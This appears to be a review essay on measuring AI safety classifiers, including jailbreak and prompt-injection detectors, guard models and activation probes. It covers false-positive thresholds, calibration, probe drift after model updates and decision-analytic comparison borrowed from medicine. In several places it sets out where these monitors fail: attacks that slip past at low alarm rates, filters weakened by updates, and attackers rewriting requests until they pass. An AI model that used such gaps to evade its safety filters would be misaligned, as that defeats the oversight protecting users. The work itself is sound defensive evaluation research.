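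Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also reduced detection. On Llama-2, the average detection rate across 12 jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of MTK's apparent success had come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts, whether or not they were jailbreaks.

This was hard to see from AUROC. For one family of jailbreaks, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3, but it detected only 11.4% and 0.2% of the attacks. This can happen when a family's scores are bunched together. If every attack scores above 93% of harmless prompts and below the other 7%, the AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. The Llama-2 result was close to this extreme, since raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have increased detection from 11.4% to 100%.

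Stricter limits widen the gap. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

Tehabsim and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current commercial filters. Anthropic's results suggest that thresholds transfer better when developers set them on real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the older type of system and one intermediate design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused less than that in production. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) likewise recommends setting thresholds on harmless text from the classifier's intended environment,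 then comparing classifiers by how much harmful text they catch at the same false-alarm rate.

### Overconfident guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. They measured expected calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4 percentage points on requests and 11.4 on answers. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%.

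The team also tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. Temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every prediction by the same number, worked better for answers, while contextual calibration worked better for requests. Contextual calibration corrects a model's general bias towards one verdict and is useful when no labelled examples are available.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the temperatures that best corrected this were between 2.7 and 9.0. A temperature of 9.0 reduces a stated confidence of 99.9% to 68%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, because the models flag anything above 50% and scaling never moves a probability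 across that threshold.

But about half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose only one message in 1,000 is harmful in real use, and harmful and harmless messages each get the same spread of scores as in Hu's data. A calibrated estimate of 90% on Hu's data would mean a real risk of about 0.9%. A company would have to recalibrate the classifier's estimates for its own traffic before treating them as probabilities.

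The guard models were better calibrated than the general models on average and raised fewer false alarms, but some still missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Among the general models, OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed 54% of harmful items.

Hu also calculated which model would have the lowest average error for different shares of harmful content, weighting each type of error by how bad it is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, OLMo-2-7B comes out best when 5% of content or less is harmful. By Hu's formula, its weighted error at 5% is 0.12 per item. Flagging nothing would give only 0.05, so OLMo-2-7B would be worse than no filter. The result changes if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, since the weighted error of flagging nothing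 then rises to 0.50.

Some newer guard models are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 0.0875 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. It also found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers but had less reliable confidence.

### When the underlying model changes

Companies often update the AI model that a classifier protects. Probes are particularly vulnerable to these updates because they take the model's activations as input, and the new version may produce different activations for the same request.

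In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates by adding noise to a classifier's numerical inputs. A small amount of noise reduced the AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Anyone monitoring confidence alone could have missed the failure. But they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from added noise, and tests of real updates have found smaller changes.

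Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied 12 kinds of update to two open models and left the probes unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training) did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most. Duan repaired the damaged probes without new labels by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the original model's, but judged the repairs by AUROC.

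Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can make a probe fail at its threshold while barely changing its AUROC. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then tested 18 cases of updates to publicly available models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no case met Duan's criteria for a damaged probe.

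An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact but pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold. If an update instead lowers every score, the filter becomes too permissive. When version 0.2 of Mistral's 7B chat model replaced version 0.1, false positives fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, which a company is unlikely to do once it has a working filter built on that model. In four cases, a new release of a chat model replaced an older one, which is closer to ordinary practice. The Mistral update made the filter too permissive, another update more than doubled the false-positive rate, and the other two had little effect.

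Shire and Kim also tried versions of Duan's repair. The repair preserved the AUROC, but one way of fitting the map left the false-positive rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested. They got better results with a simpler repair, which was to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine cases where they report this test, the average false-positive rate was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target.

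This repair needs no new labels, so a company could do it after every update. But it restores the false-positive rate only for prompts like the stored ones, so a company that stored curated prompts could still get far more false alarms on real users' prompts. A company would also need labelled harmful prompts to check how many harmful requests the updated filter catches.

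## Which medical practices carry over to AI safety classifiers

Medical researchers can compare two scores because they eventually learn which patients had the event the scores predict. A company that blocks a request rarely learns whether an answer would have done harm, and it may never learn what happened after the requests it allowed. Only some medical practices work under these conditions. Few researchers have tried them all on safety classifiers, so most judgments about which would work are inferences from what each practice requires.

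### Two filters and a million requests

In an invented example, users send an AI system a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. The company can choose between two filters.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 85 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3,800 | 500 |
| False-positive rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Positive predictive value | 2.3% | 14.5% |

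*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines a filter's safety risk as the share of attacks it misses and its utility as the share of harmless requests it lets through. By these definitions, A has a risk of 10% and a utility of 99.62%, and B has a risk of 15% and a utility of 99.95%. A's five extra catches come with 3,300 extra false alarms, or 660 each, so A is better only if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly blocking about 660 harmless ones. The percentages obscure this tradeoff because they make A look much safer with almost no loss of utility.

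Net benefit can also be used to compare a classifier with blocking nothing and blocking everything. The next table shows the harmful requests caught per million, minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how many false alarms are considered as bad as one missed harmful request.

| False alarms that one miss outweighs | Block nothing | Filter A | Filter B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
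| 5 | 0 | −670 | −15 | −199,880 |
| 100 | 0 | 52 | 80 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 86.2 | 84.5 | −900 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |

Blocking nothing is best if one miss is as bad as fewer than about six false alarms. B is best from about six to 660 false alarms per miss, and A is best from 660 to about 100,000. Above that, blocking everything is best, which in practice means the company switches the system off.

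Accuracy and the NRI would hide this choice, as they can in medicine. A system that blocked nothing would classify 99.99% of requests correctly, more than either filter does. The NRI favours A because it counts one extra catch as much as 9,999 false alarms.

A company that chooses filter A is treating one missed harmful request as at least as bad as 660 blocked harmless ones, even if it doesn't want to state a figure. The right figure surely depends on the harm. Few people would block 660 harmless requests to stop one insult, but many would block far more to stop instructions for making a pathogen. This is a reason to compare filters separately for each kind of harm.

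### What each practice needs

| Practice | What it needs | Can a safety classifier supply it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-case comparison | Stored messages that both filters can score | Yes | Researchers have done it |
| Reclassification counts | Labels where the filters disagree | Yes, at modest cost | Inference |
| Net benefit | Realistic counts and an exchange rate | Only if the company chooses a rate | Inference |
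| Calibration plot | Probabilities and many labelled cases at each level of risk | For review queues, but rarely for blocking | Partly tested, partly inference |
| External validation | Data the developers did not use | Yes, if they disclose their training data | Researchers have done it |
| Impact trial | Random assignment and measured harm | For the burden on harmless users, but hardly for harm | Inference |

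Comparing filters on the same cases is easier than comparing medical scores, because a company can run both filters on stored messages without acting on either result. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors of prompt injection on the same material. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless items, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates the work of an AI agent. Another detector, Prismor, caught 4.0% of the attacks in BIPIA and 72.2% of those in AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, rankings on the two benchmarks were essentially unrelated. Comparing PIGuard's result on one benchmark with Prismor's on the other would therefore not show which detector was better.

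Labelling is most of the work in such a comparison, and reclassification counts can reduce it. Only requests on which the filters disagree affect the difference in net benefit, just as only patients who change category affect the difference between two medical scores. If A blocks everything that B blocks, the two disagree on only 3,305 of the million requests. Reviewers who read those would find five harmful requests and 3,300 harmless ones, which gives the figure of 660 extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one. They would not need to know the prevalence of harmful requests or how many both filters missed. This is an inference from Kerr and colleagues' result for medical scores.

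Five harmful requests is still very little evidence. If the filters were equally good and disagreed on five harmful requests, one of them would catch all five by chance about one time in 16. A company choosing between A and B should collect several million more requests before relying on the 660.

### Calibration at very low risk

A calibration plot needs a probability for every message, but some filters give only a verdict. Anyone with access to a guard model's internal scores can derive a probability from them, as *TWGuard* (2026) does. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats a general-purpose language model that judges prompts as having one fixed operating point for each wording of its instructions. With one wording, the model caught 11% of hidden injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, and with another it caught 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

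Labeling is a bigger obstacle. A company that accepts 660 false alarms to catch one harmful request should block anything with a risk above about 0.15%. To check calibration near that threshold with 100 harmful examples, reviewers would have to label about 66,000 requests. Near a risk of 10%, they would need only about 1,000. Calibration plots are practical for a queue of suspicious messages awaiting human review, but much less so for automatically blocking rare harmful requests.

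Benchmark probabilities also need correcting for prevalence. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) illustrates the standard method with a hypothetical breast-imaging model. Its developers built it in a setting where 10% of scans belonged in the more suspicious of two categories, but the clinic using it had 40%. The correction multiplies the odds of each estimate by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. That ratio is six here, so an estimate of 30% becomes 72%.

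The correction usually lowers a filter's estimates, as it would on Hu's data. Suppose half the messages in a benchmark are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in real use, and the messages are otherwise alike. A company with a threshold of 0.15% should then block only messages with a benchmark estimate above about 94%.

The probability that a message breaks the rules, even if correct, differs from the probability that it leads to harm. Humpherys and Jones imagine a patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis, at 52%, is acid reflux or a similar complaint. That diagnosis carries a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting the risk of every possible diagnosis by its probability gives 5.6%, because three dangerous conditions together have a 30% chance of being the cause. By the same reasoning, a message with a 2% chance of being a serious attempt to build a weapon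 may deserve more attention than one with a 60% chance of being a mild insult. A filter that passes on only its most likely label would leave out that 2% chance.

### New settings and real effects

External validation carries over well, and safety researchers already do versions of it. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests classifiers on data sets left out of their training. Liu also searched two detectors' published training data for benchmark material and found that PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its excellent result on BIPIA was therefore closer to internal validation. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both sets of agent tasks, had no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, but it had trained on similar kinds of input.

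A new setting can also change the false alarm rate. A detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in a second set of agent tasks. This is like using a hospital score in general practice, and a buyer would need results from the kind of text the detector will screen.

Buyers should also ask how many versions the developers tried. Tehabsim and colleagues re-ran MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors they tested, with 50 different random seeds. The seed determines, among other things, which examples MTK compares prompts with. On all four language models, the seed in the released version ranked first or second by average AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but a company that rebuilt the detector with another seed should expect somewhat worse performance.

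Impact trials can measure a filter's effect on harmless users more easily than the injuries it prevents. A company can randomly assign users to filter A or B and measure how many harmless users give up, complain or rephrase their requests. But if one in 1,000 harmful requests that get an answer leads to real injury, A would prevent one more injury than B for every 200 million requests, while raising 660,000 more false alarms. No trial of ordinary size could detect that difference in injuries, and randomly assigning people to a weaker filter against weapons would be hard to defend.

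There is still as much reason to want such trials as in medicine. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a medical model can perform well after deployment and still harm patients. A filter could likewise block many harmful requests without preventing any harm, if the people who sent them easily found the answers elsewhere. A feasible substitute for a trial is to have experts try dangerous tasks in a safe setting, with and without answers that passed the filter, and compare how far they get.

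### Is there any reason to fix the false-positive rate?

Security researchers often compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend a rate of 1% for filters in real use. A low rate limits false alarms, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* points out that these interrupt legitimate work, reduce trust in the safeguard and cost money.

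Van Calster and colleagues, writing for the STRATOS group, object to cutting the ROC curve at a minimum sensitivity or specificity. They see "no decision-analytic basis" for such a minimum, because it can imply very different decision thresholds in different settings. Their objection seems to apply to AI safety classifiers too, though this is an inference because they were writing about patients.

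The two invented filters support that inference. Suppose one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, A raises 660 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request it catches, so B is better. If harmful requests become ten times as common and both filters keep the same error rates, that number falls to about 66, and the company should switch to A. The change in prevalence should decide the choice, but a rule that caps the false-positive rate doesn't respond to it. A cap of 0.1% would select B in both cases. A cap of 1% would allow both filters, and choosing the more sensitive one would select A in both cases.

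Comparing two detectors at the same false-alarm rate is sound once there is a good reason for the rate. If both raise the same number of false alarms on the same messages, the one that catches more attacks has the higher net benefit at any prevalence of attacks and any exchange rate between false alarms and caught attacks. Equal rates also keep a change of threshold from being mistaken for a better design. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a filter that reads only requests with a tiered system that also reviews some answers. When both refused the same share of harmless requests, the tiered system's advantage was small on the evaluation set and did not appear consistently on held-out data.

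The security convention is also practical, because harmless messages are plentiful and a company can measure its false-positive rate precisely without knowing the prevalence of harmful messages or how much harm a miss does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for setting a threshold that keeps either the false-positive rate or the miss rate below a chosen limit. With the simplest formula, keeping the false-positive rate below 0.05% on average takes at least 1,999 harmless examples, and that many is enough only if none of them triggers an alarm. A company could collect those in minutes, but keeping the miss rate below the same limit would take as many harmful examples, which are far harder to find.

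### When reviewers can check only 500 messages

A limit on staff time is a better justification for the security convention. Flores and colleagues combine their distinction between separate decisions and a fixed number of places with a second question, whether the evaluator knows the threshold or the number of places in advance.

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
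| Threshold or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top-ranked cases |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss, limited to plausible thresholds | AUROC or AUPRC |

A filter that blocks requests automatically belongs in the left-hand column, because blocking one request doesn't stop it from blocking another. A queue for human reviewers belongs in the right-hand column, because reviewers can check only a limited number of requests.

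Suppose reviewers can check 500 of the million requests. The 500 that filter A ranks highest include 70 harmful requests and 430 false alarms, while filter B's top 500 include 80 harmful requests and 420 false alarms. B catches more harmful requests with fewer false alarms, so it is better at any exchange rate between the two. This is why net benefit ranks models in the same order as precision, the share of checked cases that are harmful, when the number of checks is fixed, as Flores and colleagues prove.

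When harmful requests are this rare, checking 500 of every million requests also fixes the false-positive rate at between 0.04% and 0.05%. The security researchers' method and the decision-theoretic method then give nearly the same comparison. But the number of reviewers determines this rate, and 1% would be far too high because reviewers would have to check about 10,000 harmless requests per million.

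The two kinds of limit again give different results during an attack. If harmful requests rose to 2,000 per million, B would flag about 1,700 of them along with 500 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would be unchanged, but reviewers would have more than four times as many messages as they could check. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, by Singh, Shah and Vickers, offers a way to calculate a medical model's "realized net benefit", which is what it achieves when capacity is limited. The method should suit a review queue because it counts only the cases that someone can act on.

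A company can also hire more reviewers, and then the number of extra false alarms per extra catch matters again. Each of A's extra catches comes with 660 extra false alarms, which take 22 hours to review if checking a message takes two minutes. Whether a catch justifies that work depends on how much harm it prevents, which error rates don't measure.

The STRATOS group is right about how to choose a threshold, and the security researchers have a good method for comparing detectors once a threshold has been justified. The usual 1% false positive rate lacks that justification. Reporting how many attacks a detector catches at several low false positive rates, and how many harmless messages it blocks per million at each, would let each company apply its own limits.

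### Where the analogy with medicine fails

Attackers rewrite requests until a filter lets them through, whereas patients don't alter their blood tests to get past a score. A's 90 catches therefore describe only the attacks in the test. If attackers learned to evade A so that it caught 80, while B still caught 85, B would be better at any exchange rate. Tehabsim and colleagues and Liu both used fixed, published attacks, and Liu accepts that an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower its detection rate. The obvious way to improve the test is to let skilled testers see the filter's decisions and keep trying to get past it, and to repeat this regularly.

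Updating a filter to catch a new attack can weaken it against others. One filter, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. It usually missed a jailbreak that adds a specially chosen string of text to a request. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the stored harmful examples with examples of this jailbreak. With Llama-3, detection of the jailbreak rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of 11 other kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of the jailbreak fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Every update therefore needs testing on old attacks as well as new ones.

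**Outcomes** are a deeper problem, because most tests never establish whether a request the classifier missed led to any harm. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* mainly measures whether the user received an answer, which doesn't show whether the answer helped with anything harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had classed as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Experts can partly address this by taking a random sample of blocked and allowed messages and grading how much an answer to each would help someone do harm.

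If a language model does the grading, its own errors need measuring. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared small judge models with a stronger reference model. The smallest judge rated 44% of the severe failures as minor or acceptable, and two larger ones did so for about 10%. The reference model did so for 4% when it graded the same material a second time. The paper also proposes checks for comparing AI models without correct labels. Scores should separate a normal model from a copy with its refusals removed, depend more on the model under test than on the judge, and stay stable when the test is repeated. The paper tested these checks on chat models, so applying them to filters is an inference, but a filter with a deliberately raised threshold could serve as the weakened copy.

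Hospitals usually know roughly how common a disease is, but a company may not know whether 10 or 1,000 of its million requests are harmful. Random checks help little, because at a prevalence of one in 10,000, reviewers who read 10,000 random requests have a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. The company would do better to sample suspicious requests more heavily and correct for this in the calculation. It could also report results for a range of prevalences. With the same error rates, A raises 6,600 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request it catches if ten requests in a million are harmful, and 66 if 1,000 are. If one miss is worse than 10,000 false alarms, A is better anywhere in that range, so the company can choose it without a more precise estimate of prevalence.

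Requests are also linked in ways that patients mostly are not. One determined user may send 60 of the 100 harmful requests, so catching that user's style of attack could account for most of a filter's success. Another may split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking requests. False alarms also add up over the course of a task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any tool output in it. By that measure, ProtectAI v2, which flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave a false alarm with its highest possible score on a message confirming a password change.

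Counting whole conversations, tasks or users instead of single messages would deal with much of this. Confidence intervals should be calculated on the same units, and randomised trials should keep all of one user's requests in the same group. Filters that read more context may also work better. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak defences, found that defences judging a whole session generally kept false positives low, while results varied widely for those judging a single sequence.

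Net benefit is least suitable for catastrophic errors. It adds up errors, so 660 small annoyances can offset one miss, however serious its consequences. If A misses ten requests, including two for a nerve agent, and B misses 15, with none for a nerve agent, A has the higher sensitivity, but the totals don't show the two misses that are the reason to choose B. Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures separately because a good average can hide them. In their comparison of two chat models for a Norwegian public body, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

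A company could do the same by testing filters on the gravest harms separately, with a much higher exchange rate, and using net benefit for the rest. It could also rule out any filter that misses too many of the gravest requests. That limit would be another fixed error rate, open to the same objection from decision theory, but it may be easier to defend than an invented exchange rate for mass death. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because only a filter that blocks everything is guaranteed to miss nothing.

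### Free text and open-ended tasks

In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn against using decision curves as a general measure of usefulness for free text, open-ended dialogue or unconstrained multistep tool use. A decision curve needs a defined event, a probability of that event and one action that depends on that probability. An AI system's answer to a patient has none of these. It may be right about the diagnosis, wrong about the dose and unclear about when to seek help.

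Filters A and B can still be compared despite the warning. The requests are free text, but each filter either blocks or allows each one, and reviewers can define in advance what counts as harmful. Because of the warning, though, a filter's net benefit shouldn't be used to measure how safe or useful the whole AI system is.

Agents that carry out long tasks fall in between, because the timing of an alarm matters. Schirmer and colleagues measured this delay for monitors that watched language models solve maths problems step by step. Their simple threshold monitors raised correct alarms after about half of the steps, earlier than more complex monitors that sometimes caught more errors. Net benefit would count an alarm at the last step as a full success. For an agent that can send money or delete files, evaluators would have to define the event as a harmful action that the filter failed to stop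 in time.
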